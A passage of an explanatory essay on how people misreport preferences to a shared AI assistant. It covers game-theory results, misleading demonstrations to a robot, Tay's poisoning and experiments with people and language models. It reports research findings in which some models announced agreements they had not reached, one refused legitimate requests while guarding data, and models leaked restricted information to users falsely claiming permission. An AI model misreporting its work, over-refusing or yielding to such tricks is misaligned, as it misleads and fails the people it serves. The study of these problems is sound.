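Sally then gains nothing by claiming more or less, and the employer learns her ability exactly. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) proved in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* that such full revelation is possible for a wide range of costs if the scale has no upper end. In their example with a scale that starts at zero, the least able sender tells the truth, and the overstatement approaches b/k as ability rises.

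Sally's exaggeration fools nobody, but she still bears its cost. If she stopped, the employer would still subtract for exaggeration and so underrate her. Her cost is k(b/k)², or b²/k, so it rises as k falls, even though a lower k makes a lie of any given size less costly. With b at 0.1, her cost is 0.01 if k is 1 and 0.04 if k is ¼ (own arithmetic).

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) studies applicants who report their ability on a scale with a highest possible claim. Kartik lists three sources of lying costs: audits that punish false statements, the effort of faking evidence, and a dislike of lying. Because everyone overstates, some applicants below the top ability already make the highest claim, so abler ones can't claim more. He proved that if abler applicants never claim less than weaker ones, no equilibrium reveals every applicant's ability, however high the lying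 costs are. In the equilibria he considers most plausible, applicants below some cutoff reveal their ability exactly, and those above it all make the highest claim.

Even a moderate cost makes reports much more informative. When b is 0.25, abilities are evenly spread and losses are squared, costless reports convey nothing. By Kartik's formulas, reports convey 62% of the information if k is ¼ and 96% if k is 1 (own arithmetic). The earlier advice to let a single informed person decide also changes, because Kartik's calculations show that listening beats delegating for any b once k reaches ¼.

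A listener who sometimes believes everything creates a similar cost, because an inflated claim then moves the listener further than the sender wants. In Kartik and colleagues' example, if an assistant takes reports literally with probability q and otherwise corrects for exaggeration, senders overstate by b/q on an unbounded scale. With b at 0.1 and q at 0.2, the overstatement is 0.5. On the thermostat's scale, the assistant would be 4 °C off whenever it took a report literally (own arithmetic), so deliberately building in credulity would be a mistake.

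Costs also change what happens when two people know the same fact and want opposite things. In *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021), two such people report to someone who must choose between two options, such as replacing a boiler or keeping it. Lying costs more the further it strays from the truth. Babbling is no longer an equilibrium, but every equilibrium involves some misreporting. Some equilibria reveal everything to the listener, but the listener's beliefs in them are implausible. In the equilibria Vaccari defends, each person sometimes tells the truth, and both always do when the facts are extreme enough, because a lie big enough to win would cost more than winning is worth.

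### Trial days for a literal assistant

The assistant can discourage false reports by making them lead to uncomfortable temperatures. Suppose each housemate first spends a day alone in the house at the temperature they asked for, and the assistant then sets the thermostat to the average of the reports for ten days. If each of those ten days has weight 1, a housemate who prefers a and reports r loses c(r − a)² from the day alone, where c is 0.1.

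Measure both from the middle of the scale, so that u is the report's distance from 0.5 and d is the taste's. If the other n − 1 reports average 0.5, Ann's expected loss, apart from a part she can't change, is

(u/n − d)² + c(u − d)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives (u/n − d)/n + c(u − d) = 0. Multiplying by n² and solving for u gives

u = d × (n + cn²)/(1 + cn²).

Without a cost, this reduces to the earlier result that people multiply their distance from the middle by n. With c at 0.1, the factor is 2.4/1.4 = 1.71 for two people and 9.6/4.6 = 2.09 for six. If Ann wants 20.8 °C, she asks for 21.4 °C in a house of two and 21.7 °C in a house of six, compared with 21.6 °C and 24 °C when reports are free.

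The factor can also be written as 1 + (n − 1)/(1 + cn²), which falls back toward 1 in large groups. In a hostel of a hundred, Ann's report hardly moves the setting, but her trial day is just as uncomfortable as it would be in a small house. When c is 0.1, exaggeration is greatest in a house of four, where the factor is 2.15.

The captured gain comes from the earlier formula, with this factor in place of n. The last column also subtracts what people lose on their trial days by asking for temperatures they don't like (own arithmetic).

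| People | Factor at c = 0.1 | Captured gain, free reports | Captured gain, c = 0.1 | After subtracting lying costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.71 | 75% | 83% | 79% |
| 6 | 2.09 | 31% | 73% | 57% |
| 20 | 1.46 | 10% | 90% | 70% |
| 100 | 1.10 | 2% | 99% | 91% |

If the dial went far enough, a Bayesian assistant could learn every taste exactly, as in the model without an upper end. In a house of two with c at 0.1, people would overstate by a factor of 2.16, so the dial would have to run from 11.4 to 28.6 °C. Someone who likes 24 °C would spend a day at 28.6 °C to show it. The lying costs would use up 27% of the value of full information, leaving 73% (own arithmetic), compared with the 75% that two free buttons capture.

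### Gibbard's theorem and learning by watching

An assistant can also watch what people do instead of asking them. Robots often learn this way, from demonstrations of a task. In the two 2020 papers on multi-principal assistance games, several people each give a demonstration, and the assistant infers what each person values and acts to maximize the total value for the group.

Fickinger and colleagues showed in the first paper, from July, that this is a form of voting in which the demonstrations are the ballots and the robot's behavior is the result. They could therefore apply a theorem that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973. It covers procedures without chance in which everyone has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. Gibbard called these procedures "straightforward". As with the labelers, any such procedure either has a dictator or chooses between two fixed options.

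Gibbard extended this result in 1978 to procedures that involve chance. A straightforward procedure of this kind must be a lottery over rules that each either have only two possible outcomes or let one person alone choose from a menu of lotteries. The July paper applies both versions of the result when the demonstrations themselves hardly matter to the people giving them.

The theorem doesn't apply to the thermostat because each person has a single favourite temperature on a line. Payments are another way around the theorem. In their December follow-up, Fickinger and colleagues reject both approaches for their setting, because real tasks can have several good solutions with bad ones in between, and they don't want money to change hands. They then ask whether a useful lie, even if one exists, might be too hard to find.

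It isn't, at least for a common learning method. The method assumes that people act almost optimally and that rewards are a weighted sum of features, such as time spent on each kind of terrain. It looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most likely. At the best weights, the robot's expected feature totals equal the average of the demonstrated ones. A demonstrator who wants the totals F from the robot should therefore come as close as possible to demonstrating

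N × F − (the sum of everyone else's totals),

where N is the number of people. With one feature and other people who average 0.5, this is exactly the exaggeration that a literal thermostat invites. Fickinger and colleagues proved that a computer can find the best misleading demonstration in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows manageably with the size of the problem.

In their July experiment, two simulated people moved for 40 steps on a five-by-six grid with three features. The second person valued the features at 0.9, 1 and 0. When the first person cared only about the first feature, the second person did best by showing her true favourite route. When the first person cared only about the third feature, the solver found a misleading route that served her better. So whether she benefits from misleading the robot depends on the other person's preferences. The calculation assumes she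 knows the other person's demonstration in advance, which a real demonstrator seldom would.

### Work that matters to the person doing it

The remedy in both papers is for the robot to learn from work whose results the person has to live with. In the December paper, a person's payoff is β times the reward from their own demonstration, plus the reward from what the robot does afterwards. The authors call a procedure with a high enough β "collegial".

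If all rewards are whole numbers no larger than M, every mechanism is straightforward when β > M. If rewards can be any real numbers, every mechanism is straightforward when β > M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between anyone's best reward and their next best. This is because a person who demonstrates anything but their favourite loses at least β × γ, and the robot can't make up more than M of that loss.

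For a single choice, such as a vote, this works, except that people with two equal favourites may still choose between them strategically. For a task with many steps, the stated bound is too low, because M caps the reward for one step and the robot collects rewards on all of them. Suppose each step pays 0 or 1, so M is 1, and β is 2. A badly designed robot might do what Ann wants for 40 steps if and only if her demonstration contains one deliberate slip. She loses 2 by slipping and gains up to 40 (own check). M therefore has to cap the reward for the whole task.

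On a continuous thermostat, γ is zero because there is always a temperature slightly different from the favourite. No finite cost makes people exactly honest, which matches the exaggeration factor staying above 1 for every c. If tastes and reports come in whole degrees, the general bound requires a β above 64, but that bound covers every possible rule. For two strangers and an assistant that averages, a cost above 1.25 is enough (own arithmetic).

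The July paper gets the same effect from repetition. Each person chooses among a machine's options T times, and then the robot chooses once. It counts each person's most frequent choice as their vote and picks the option with the most votes. To change her vote, Ann has to choose something else at least half the time. If her best option is worth at most C and beats the next one by more than ε, honesty is her best strategy whenever T > 2C/ε. With values of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, each person has to give about seven demonstrations for one robot decision (own arithmetic).

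Smaller weights also help, and the two papers measure how much with an example of three voters and three options. The option with the most votes wins, and a random draw settles ties. Each voter's values for the options, u₁, u₂ and u₃ from best to worst, add up to 1. A false vote can help a voter only if one of the other two votes for her second choice and the other votes for her third. An honest vote then produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 on average, while a vote for her second choice gives her u₂. So she may gain by lying if u₂ > 1/3, which is true of one third of all possible sets of values.

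If she also receives the value of the option she demonstrates, with β = 1, honesty gives her u₁ + 1/3 and lying gives her 2u₂. She does better by lying only if 2u₂ − u₁ > 1/3, which is true in one ninth of cases. For any β, the share is 1/(3(1 + 2β)) (own derivation).

The December paper correctly gives this fall from 1/3 to 1/9. The July paper gives 1/9 as the proportion open to manipulation when people announce their preferences but not when they demonstrate them. That proportion should be 2/9, which is 1/3 minus 1/9. The July figure appears to be the proportion still open to manipulation when people demonstrate their preferences.

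Both figures count voters who would lie in some situation, so actual lies would be rarer. If Ann thinks the other two are equally likely to vote for each option, a false vote never helps her, even if β is zero (own arithmetic).

### Tay and the work account

The December paper illustrates the remedy with Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that pranksters taught to repeat racist messages. It lists three faults. First, people knew they could manipulate Tay's inputs. Second, Tay's makers wanted it to imitate a normal person, while its users wanted entertainment. Third, some users wanted offensive entertainment that others didn't, and pushed for it by sending extreme messages in large numbers. The authors aim their remedy at the manipulable inputs and the extreme messages. They argue that the problem would not have occurred if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where a racist message costs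 its sender something.

The claim about racism is probably right, although nobody tested it. But a chatbot trained on work email learns how people write when their manager might read it, which is also a distortion. The cost makes people honest only if it is lowest when they show what they really want, and at work it may be lowest when they show what their employer wants.

### What a favourite leaves out

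Even honest demonstrations can mislead an assistant, because one act reveals a person's favourite but not how much they like the other options. In the earlier example with values of (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6), each person demonstrates an end option. Nobody demonstrates the middle one, although its total value is 0.8 and each end option's is 0.6. Fickinger and colleagues proved in July that with one person who always picks the best option, the assistant can avoid any loss. With several such people, its total loss grows in proportion to time for some preferences.

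Their answer is to have people show their full ranking by choosing options over several rounds. In each round, everyone chooses an option, and the robot carries it out only if that person hasn't chosen it before. An option earns one point when someone chooses it first, half a point when someone chooses it second, a third when third, and so on. After each round, there is a chance that the robot stops and picks an option at random. If it reaches the end without stopping, it picks an option with a probability proportional to its points. People choose their favourites first because they prefer rewards sooner. The July text gives the stopping chance as 1/2^(1/M), where M is now the number of options, and the December paper gives 1 − 1/2^(1/M). December's version is probably the intended one, since it gives a 50% chance of a random pick over all M rounds, while July's would stop a three-option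 game after the first round 79% of the time (own arithmetic).

Both papers prove that the distortion of this procedure grows no faster than a constant times √(M log M). Distortion is the best possible total divided by the total the procedure achieves on average, in the worst case. Picking at random has a distortion of up to M. For 100 options, that is up to 100, while √(M log M) is about 21 before the constant (own arithmetic).

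The guarantee is about worst cases, and it doesn't help in the example that motivated it. The middle option gets half a point from each person, or 1 in all, and each end option gets 1⅓. The robot picks the middle with probability 3/11, which gives an average total of 0.655, slightly less than the 0.667 from picking at random (own arithmetic).

The procedure also seems to need no lying cost. Drawing an option in proportion to its points is the same as drawing a person at random and then a position from their ranking, with higher positions more likely. A person's ranking has no effect when someone else is drawn, so an honest ranking is best even if the demonstrations are worth nothing. This is one of the lotteries Gibbard's theorem permits, so honesty here depends on leaving the decision partly to chance.

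### Waste, unequal costs and small stakes

A penalty for lying can waste much of the benefit it brings. In houses of three to twenty people, the trial days at c = 0.1 leave housemates worse off than two free buttons would, once the discomfort of the trial days is counted. The waste disappears if the penalty is so large that nobody lies. It therefore makes more sense to learn from choices people already make and live with, such as how each housemate sets their own bedroom radiator, than to invent a penalty.

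A cost also restrains some people more than others. Suppose a false trial day bothers Ann ten times as much as it bothers Bob, who is out until the evening, so that c is 1 for her and 0.1 for him. Her factor is 1.2 and his is 1.71. If she wants 18.4 °C and he wants 21.6 °C, the literal assistant sets 20.4 °C instead of 20 °C (own arithmetic). When the cost is money, the richer person can usually better afford to lie. The December paper makes this point about voting systems that charge people for expressing strong preferences, where differences in wealth make it hard to infer how much people care from what they will pay.

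The stakes may also be too small to reduce exaggeration much. If one trial day settles the heating for a year, c is 1/365, and six housemates exaggerate by a factor of 5.55 instead of 6. The July paper notes that people put less weight on their own demonstrations the more often the robot acts afterwards. Collegial learning therefore works worst for assistants that take over most of the work, which are the ones people would most like to trust.

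In the model of Kleine Buening and colleagues, people who label training data care only about how the trained system behaves and face no penalty for a false label. Several researchers have proposed payments that make honesty worthwhile for labelers, often by extending a standard auction design in which people pay for the effect of their reports on others. Kleine Buening and colleagues prefer their median method because such payments are often impractical.

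Few researchers have followed up the collegial idea directly. Work on assistance games still mostly concerns one person, as in the 2026 paper by Lazarski and Fernández Fisac. The closest evidence about real people comes from a music study by Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*. They gave 750 participants a custom music player and told half of them that they would get personal recommendations at the end. Participants told that the algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those told that it relied mainly on listening time. Those told to expect recommendations also behaved differently from the other half on almost every measure. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of participants said that they adjust their behavior on their own apps, and some said they ignore songs they enjoy to avoid getting too many like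 them.

Skipping a song you enjoy is a small sacrifice, like sitting through a cold trial day, and people do it to influence what comes later. These listeners were teaching a system that served only them, so the study doesn't show that they would mislead a system they shared with others. But it does suggest that an assistant can't assume an act is honest just because the person enjoys or suffers the result.

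## Testing the predictions on people and on language models

An experimenter can measure how much people distort their reports if she knows their true tastes, which is easiest when she assigns them. Each participant privately receives a number from 0 to 1, sends a report, and earns more money the closer the final setting is to that number. The assistant writes down its estimate of each person's taste and then chooses the setting. The experimenter calculates the surviving share from the tastes and the estimates, and can compare it with 0% for babbling, 75% for two messages, 100% for full revelation, and the best equilibrium, which is 86% in a house of two and 78% in a house of six. In a real house, the temperature each person chooses when home alone could replace the assigned number.

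The result depends on which estimates she uses. If the assistant provides them, the share also reflects the assistant's mistakes. If she fits a statistical rule to some of the reports and tests it on the rest, the share shows how much an ideal listener could have learned from the reports. She can also take every report at face value. A share near 100% doesn't prove that people were honest, because a fitted rule can undo a lie that everyone tells in the same way. So she should also calculate the captured gain from the settings the assistant chose.

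About 50 independent reports are enough to tell 75% from 86% in a house of two, since the standard error is then about 3 percentage points. In a house of six the gap is only 3 points, so the same confidence takes more than 500 reports (own arithmetic). An easier test is to count the reports that land exactly on an end of the scale. If people expect the assistant to average their numbers, the theory predicts that at least half of the reports will land there, while honest reports almost never do.

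### Two managers and a coordinator

The closest laboratory match to a shared assistant is the experiment in Evdokimov and Garfagnini's *Communication and behavior in organizations* (2019). In it, 238 undergraduates in Mexico City played the game of Alonso and colleagues, which corresponds to the house where Ann and Bob have separate radiators.

Each manager privately saw a number from −1 to 1, in steps of 0.01, which was the best decision for their own division. Both then sent a number from the same range to a third participant, the coordinator, who made the decisions for both divisions. A manager lost points for the squared distance between their division's decision and their private number, and for the squared distance between the two decisions. In some sessions, the second distance counted a third as much as the first, and in others three times as much. The coordinator lost the average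 of what the two managers lost. Afterwards everyone guessed the numbers they hadn't seen and lost points for bad guesses. In other sessions there was no coordinator, and the managers sent messages to each other and made their own decisions. Everyone played 15 paid rounds, with new partners and randomly drawn roles each time.

*Supplement to “Communication and behavior in organizations”* (Evdokimov and Garfagnini, 2019) gives the theoretical predictions and repeats the main measurement in several ways. The table shows its figures for the sessions with a coordinator, converted into surviving shares, with standard errors in percentage points (own arithmetic).

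| Measure | Matching counts a third as much | Matching counts three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Best equilibrium | 94% | 88% |
| Participants' guesses | 82% (8) | 60% (21) |
| Guesses in the last five rounds | 88% (5) | 76% (17) |
| Messages taken at face value | 90% (5) | 75% (15) |
| Guesses, leaving out changes of sign | 97% (1) | 90% (5) |

Evdokimov and Garfagnini describe communication as close to optimal, because the shares they measured with a coordinator aren't significantly below the best equilibrium. The data rule out babbling, but the standard errors are so large that the results fit an equilibrium with two messages, which keeps 75%, about as well as they fit the best one. Even the standard errors are rough, because there were only four sessions of each kind.

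The guesses were also less accurate than the messages. Copying each message would have kept 90% and 75% of the information, while the guesses kept 82% and 60%. Part of the loss probably came from typing errors. Participants had to enter a minus sign for every negative number, and forgetting it turns a strong preference for cold into a strong preference for heat. A slider would avoid this problem. Leaving out every case in which a message or guess had the wrong sign raises the shares to 97% and 90%, although this also removes any deliberate lie of that size.

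When matching counted little, managers who wrote directly to each other conveyed less than predicted, 57% rather than 79%. Managers conveyed significantly more to the coordinator, as Alonso and colleagues predict. When matching counted a lot, the two arrangements didn't differ significantly.

### Good reports, poorly used

Coordinators lost far more by misusing what they learned than by learning too little. The best decision for each division is a weighted average of the two estimated numbers, with more weight on the division's own. When matching counted a third as much, the best weights were 0.71 and 0.29, but the coordinators used 0.95 and 0.05 on average. When matching counted three times as much, the best weights were 0.54 and 0.46, but they used 0.66 and 0.34.

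Suppose Ann wants 22 °C in her room and Bob wants 18 °C in his, and each cares a third as much about the two rooms matching as about getting their own preferred temperature. A good coordinator would set the rooms 1.7 °C apart. The average coordinator in the experiment would have set them 3.6 °C apart, giving each person nearly the temperature they asked for but leaving the rooms poorly matched (own arithmetic).

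Groups lost 1.90 points per round over all the sessions, including those without a coordinator, compared with 0.51 in the best equilibrium. Evdokimov and Garfagnini attribute 94% of the extra loss to poor decisions and 6% to poor communication. In the sessions with a coordinator, the share due to poor decisions was about 80% when matching counted little and 93% when it counted a lot (own calculation from the supplement). The coordinators did not improve significantly over the 15 rounds.

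The error shrank in two further sessions, with 30 participants, where everyone could see all the numbers. The average coordinator in those sessions gave matching about the right importance, which suggests that uncertainty about the managers' numbers caused the problem. The typical coordinator, however, matched the decisions too closely, which is the opposite mistake. In the simulations, ordinary dislike of risk explains 4% to 17% of the error, and dislike of not knowing how the managers chose their messages explains 16% to 50%. Coordinators may also have rewarded managers for sharing information by giving them what they asked for. The experiment can't separate these last two explanations.

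An assistant can't make this mistake with a single thermostat, because there is only one setting. It could make it with separate radiators, a calendar, or any other job where it can grant each person's request and leave everyone with the resulting conflict. A program that calculates the weights would avoid the mistake, but a language model that reads the requests and uses its judgment might not. That seems worth testing before focusing on the last few points of surviving share.

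### How honest people were

Most messages in the experiment were exactly true. In the sessions with a coordinator, the average participant sent a false number 28% of the time when matching counted little and 42% of the time when it counted a lot. Of the 238 participants, 75 never sent a false number. The average distance between message and truth was 0.04 when matching counted little and 0.09 when it counted a lot, or 0.15 and 0.35 °C on the thermostat's scale. If managers had expected a coordinator to believe every number and then decide perfectly, the most profitable lies would have averaged 0.10 and 0.21 (own arithmetic).

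It would be easy to conclude that people are more honest than is good for them, but the coordinators' mistake changes the incentive to lie. Suppose the coordinator gives a manager's own message the weight w and the other manager's the weight 1 − w. When matching counts a third as much, a manager with the number θ who reports m expects to lose

3(wm − θ)² + (2w − 1)²m²,

plus a part that doesn't depend on m. The best report is therefore

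m = θ × 3w/(3w² + (2w − 1)²).

If the coordinators had put the right weight of 0.71 on the raw messages, the managers' best report would have been 1.25 times the truth. They actually put a weight of about 0.91 on them, so the best report was 0.87 times the truth. When matching counted three times as much, the best report was 1.05 times the truth, instead of the 1.75 that the right weight would give (own arithmetic, from estimates in the supplement). The managers had little reason to exaggerate, because the coordinators were already giving them most of what they wanted. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people stay honest with an assistant that compromises properly.

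Experiments with one informed sender give better evidence of honesty. According to Hasani Balyani and colleagues, these experiments regularly find that people convey less as their interests move further from the listener's, as Crawford and Sobel predict, but often more than the most informative equilibrium allows. Cai and Wang reported both patterns in 2006, and Blume, Lai and Lim surveyed related experiments in 2020. However, Evdokimov and Garfagnini cite a 2017 study by Wilson and Vespa in which pairs played the same game repeatedly and ended up close to babbling, although they could have sustained honesty. Housemates also deal with one another repeatedly, so that result may be as relevant to them as Cai and Wang's.

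A designer can use the share of honest people to choose between a slider and two buttons. Suppose a fraction h of people always tell a literal assistant the truth, and the rest exaggerate as much as benefits them. In a house of n people, averaging slider answers loses ((n − 1)/n)² of the gain if everyone exaggerates, and (1 − h) times that if a fraction h is honest. In a house of six, averaging then does better than two buttons once h is above 64%. The threshold is 44% in a house of three, and in a house of two averaging is at least as good for any h (own arithmetic). This assumes that honest people have the same tastes as people who exaggerate. In the coordinator sessions, 58% to 72% of messages were exactly true, close to the threshold for a house of six, but the incentive to lie there was small. A designer would have to measure h for their own assistant.

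These findings, together with the steady exaggeration that Minozzi and Woon observed, suggest that a real house would contain both honest people and exaggerators, and that an assistant could tell them apart only by watching them over time.

### People who steer a recommender

Laboratory participants know they are in a game, but people who use a music service may not think of a "like" as a message. Evidence that they choose their likes strategically would therefore show that the problem reaches ordinary products. Cen and colleagues tested this in a music study with 657 participants, after excluding people with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme behavior.

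Everyone listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. In the first, all participants were asked to behave as they would on a service such as Spotify. Before the second, a third of them read that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, a third read that it would give more weight to listening time, and a third read nothing new. The songs came in random order for everyone, so any difference in behavior came from what people believed about the algorithm.

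Participants who expected the algorithm to track likes and dislikes used those buttons 11.7 times on average, and those who expected it to track listening time used them 6.4 times. The ratio is about 1.8, slightly below the 1.9 in the paper's abstract. Compared with people who read nothing new, the first group pressed the buttons 2.9 more times and the second 3.0 fewer times, although the second group's instructions never mentioned the buttons. The effect on listening time was weaker and not statistically significant.

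Half of the participants expected personal recommendations at the end. They pressed the like and dislike buttons 3.6 times more than the other half and skipped 3.0 more songs within five seconds. People under 35 responded mainly by skipping, and older people mainly by pressing buttons. Cen and colleagues take this as evidence that participants weren't just doing what they thought the researchers wanted, since nobody had told them to skip songs or click around the player.

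One result doesn't fit the strategic explanation well. If people changed their behavior to get better recommendations, the description of the algorithm should have mattered more to those who expected recommendations, but it mattered about equally to both groups. Some of the response to the descriptions may therefore be habit or a wish to follow instructions. The effect of expecting recommendations is more convincing evidence of strategic behavior.

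The survey afterwards asked whether people try to "talk" to their own algorithms or hide things from them. The researchers had ChatGPT count the answers in ten separate sessions, and reported that 47% clearly did, 28% did not, and 25% gave unclear answers. The figure for "yes" varied between sessions with a standard deviation of 19 points, so the survey can't support an estimate more precise than "about half". The comments show a wide range of methods. One person gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they wanted to hear similar bands. Others keep several accounts or open links in a private window so that the algorithm doesn't learn from them.

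These listeners expected individual recommendations, not shared ones, and many distorted their behavior to help the algorithm understand them, as the person with the paperclips and staples did for the robot. The researchers didn't know anyone's true taste in music, so they couldn't measure exaggeration or calculate a surviving share. The study does show that people form a theory of how a system interprets their behavior and act on it, as all the equilibrium models assume.

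The participants who didn't expect recommendations were in a situation a little more like sharing an assistant. They read that the study would learn what the general population likes, and they gave less feedback. A housemate might likewise put less effort into a report that an assistant merges with many others. But these participants also had nothing to gain from the result, so it's unclear whether they gave less feedback because their answers would be combined with other people's or because they didn't care about the result.

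### Language models as senders

People may soon use software to report their preferences. If Ann asked a language model to tell the shared assistant what she wants, the result would depend on whether the model exaggerates for her. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested language models in a related position, as the single informed sender in Crawford and Sobel's game.

Each of eight models was given a number from 0 to 1, was told that it would do best if the listener's guess exceeded that number by a fixed bias b, and then wrote one short message. The four positive biases ranged from 0.01 to 0.12, and the best equilibria for them have seven, four, three and two messages, respectively. One version of the prompt simply stated the payoffs, another told the model to maximize its own payoff, and a third stressed honesty. The whole study covers 39,569 messages.

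With these three prompts, the models typically stated the number plus the bias. At b = 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum, and the choice of prompt made almost no difference. A listener who knows this pattern can subtract b and recover the true number. The researchers scored how informative the messages were with a measure from information theory that is 0 when they reveal nothing and 1 when they place the number within the right twentieth of the scale. At b = 0.12, the models averaged 0.82, compared with 0.18 for the best equilibrium.

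The difference is smaller by the measure used for the thermostat. The typical loss to the sender at b = 0.12 implies that about 98% of the variance survived, while the best equilibrium allows 58% (own arithmetic). Fine detail raises the information-theoretic score a lot but matters little for a thermostat.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues argue that the models' behavior was also the choice that served them best. Their listener was a statistical rule fitted to the messages that each model had sent. Against such a listener, a sender who reveals everything loses only b², while one who plays the equilibrium loses b² plus the variance that remains. But this result depends on fitting the rule after the messages are sent. If the rule stayed fixed and kept subtracting b, a model that added 2b would get exactly what it wanted, and Sally's escalation would begin again. The models had no chance to discover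 this in the test, because each message was a single move without feedback, so the results don't show how they would behave over repeated exchanges.

In another condition, the researchers told the models how many intervals the best equilibrium has. Four newer models that reason before they answer stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The four older models almost never did. The newer models may have calculated the intervals or recalled a standard formula. When the researchers gave an impossible number of intervals, only Gemini 3.5 Flash regularly ignored it and stated the correct intervals, in 9% to 35% of its messages. So some models can be strategically vague when given a hint, but they weren't unprompted.

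The study also shows that a fitted rule can mismeasure the surviving share. The original rule related the first number in each message to the truth. That worked for bare numbers, but some models answered with the number of an interval and others with its two ends. At b = 0.01, GPT-5.5 named the correct interval almost perfectly in 80% of its messages, but the rule scored it as nearly uninformative, at 0.17. A rule that treated each kind of message separately scored it at 0.54. The researchers noticed the error only by reading the messages themselves. An experimenter who lets housemates write freely will have the same problem with messages such as "a bit warmer", "22" and "between 20 and 22".

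Each model in this study had one listener and a bias in a fixed direction. Ann's model would have to decide which way to shift her stated preference, and by how much, without knowing the other housemates' tastes. The results don't show whether it would add a fixed amount, multiply her distance from the middle, or pass on what she said unchanged.

### Language models that serve several people

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies the shared assistant itself. It starts from the problem that chat models learn from conversations with one user. The interfaces it tested have no separate roles for different end users, so messages from several people reach the model as one block of text with names attached. Ann's and Bob's reports would reach an assistant the same way in a group chat built on such an interface.

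They describe the assistant's task as maximizing a weighted sum of the users' payoffs, subject to rules about who may overrule whom and who may see what. The thermostat's assistant maximizes this sum with equal weights and no such rules. They then gave 26 models three kinds of task in which the users were fictional office workers.

In one task, users with different levels of authority gave conflicting instructions, and the model had to pick the ones to follow and carry them out. Conflict made nearly all the models less accurate. Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out instructions correctly 86% of the time when users agreed and 62% when they didn't. The strongest models lost less accuracy. GLM-5.3, for example, fell from 94% to 91%. The correct answer depended on the users' ranking, which a shared house doesn't have. The researchers warn that their fixed hierarchy is part of the test, not a recommendation.

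Another task tested whether the model kept restricted information from unauthorized users who tried tricks such as falsely claiming permission. Protection generally weakened as the conversation went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. This matters for a house because Bob's answer carries less information if he can get Ann's from the assistant first. Models that guarded information well often refused legitimate requests too. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but 60.4 for usefulness to people who did have permission.

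The remaining task, arranging a meeting, is the closest to collecting reports. The model must ask participants when they are free, notice who hasn't answered, and find a time that suits everyone who has to attend. The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded in 80% of cases. Most models did worse when participants revealed their availability bit by bit, and larger groups made the task harder. Some weaker models announced an agreement before they had asked everybody.

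Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, simulated the people in this task. The scheduler succeeds if it satisfies the availability they state, whether or not they told the truth. Suppose Bob would rather sleep on Tuesday morning, so he says he is busy. A scheduler that treats every such claim as a fixed constraint scores perfectly and gives him a veto. In the heating example, a literal assistant at least averages his exaggeration with other people's reports.

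Yang and colleagues note that models without a clear rule for settling conflicts may favor whoever words their request most forcefully. That would reward exaggeration even more than averaging does, but none of their scores measures whether models do this. They say the benchmark tests whether models comply with stated rules, and they leave the general problem of combining people's preferences to future work.

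Neither study measures whether a language model discounts exaggerated reports. Hasani Balyani and colleagues used a fitted rule as the listener, and the users in the other study were never paid to exaggerate.

### A test for discounting

A designer can run the missing test without human participants by giving a model reports from invented housemates whose tastes she has generated. In one version the reports are honest, and in the other each housemate exaggerates by whatever amount would serve them best if the assistant averaged the reports.

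An assistant that expects this exaggeration can divide a report's distance from the middle by n and recover the taste exactly, unless the report is at an end of the scale. The tastes behind those extreme reports lie in one of two outer intervals, each of length (n − 1)/(2n), and the assistant's best estimate is the interval's midpoint. The share of the gain that it loses is the sum of the cubed lengths,

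2 × ((n − 1)/(2n))³ = (n − 1)³/(4n³).

The table compares this assistant with a literal one (own arithmetic).

| Reports | Assistant | Captured gain, 2 people | Captured gain, 6 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Literal | 100% | 100% |
| Honest | Discounts | 75% | 31% |
| Exaggerated | Literal | 75% | 31% |
| Exaggerated | Discounts | 97% | 86% |

In a house of six, the predictions differ enough to tell apart in a small number of trials. Suppose three people report 24 °C, two report 16 °C and one reports 21.6 °C. A literal assistant sets 20.9 °C, and one that discounts correctly sets 20.4 °C (own arithmetic). A language model's answers to a few hundred such cases would show which of the two it resembles, or whether it does something else, such as choosing the most common report.

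A good assistant should discount reports only when people are exaggerating, which it can partly infer from the reports themselves. In a house of six, most exaggerated reports fall exactly on an end of the scale, and honest ones almost never do. The designer should therefore mix honest and exaggerating houses without telling the model which is which. She can then repeat the test with an added sentence explaining that the housemates expect their numbers to be averaged. If the model discounts only after reading that sentence, it can discount but doesn't do so unprompted, which is the pattern the newer models showed with the intervals.

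Real housemates would react when the assistant discounted their reports, which the invented ones never do. The 86% is higher than the 78% that the best equilibrium allows in a house of six, and it would shrink as people noticed the correction and exaggerated more. So the designer also needs to test the assistant with paid participants who play many rounds with it, and she should judge it by the later rounds. For comparison, half of the groups could use the median with fixed reports instead.
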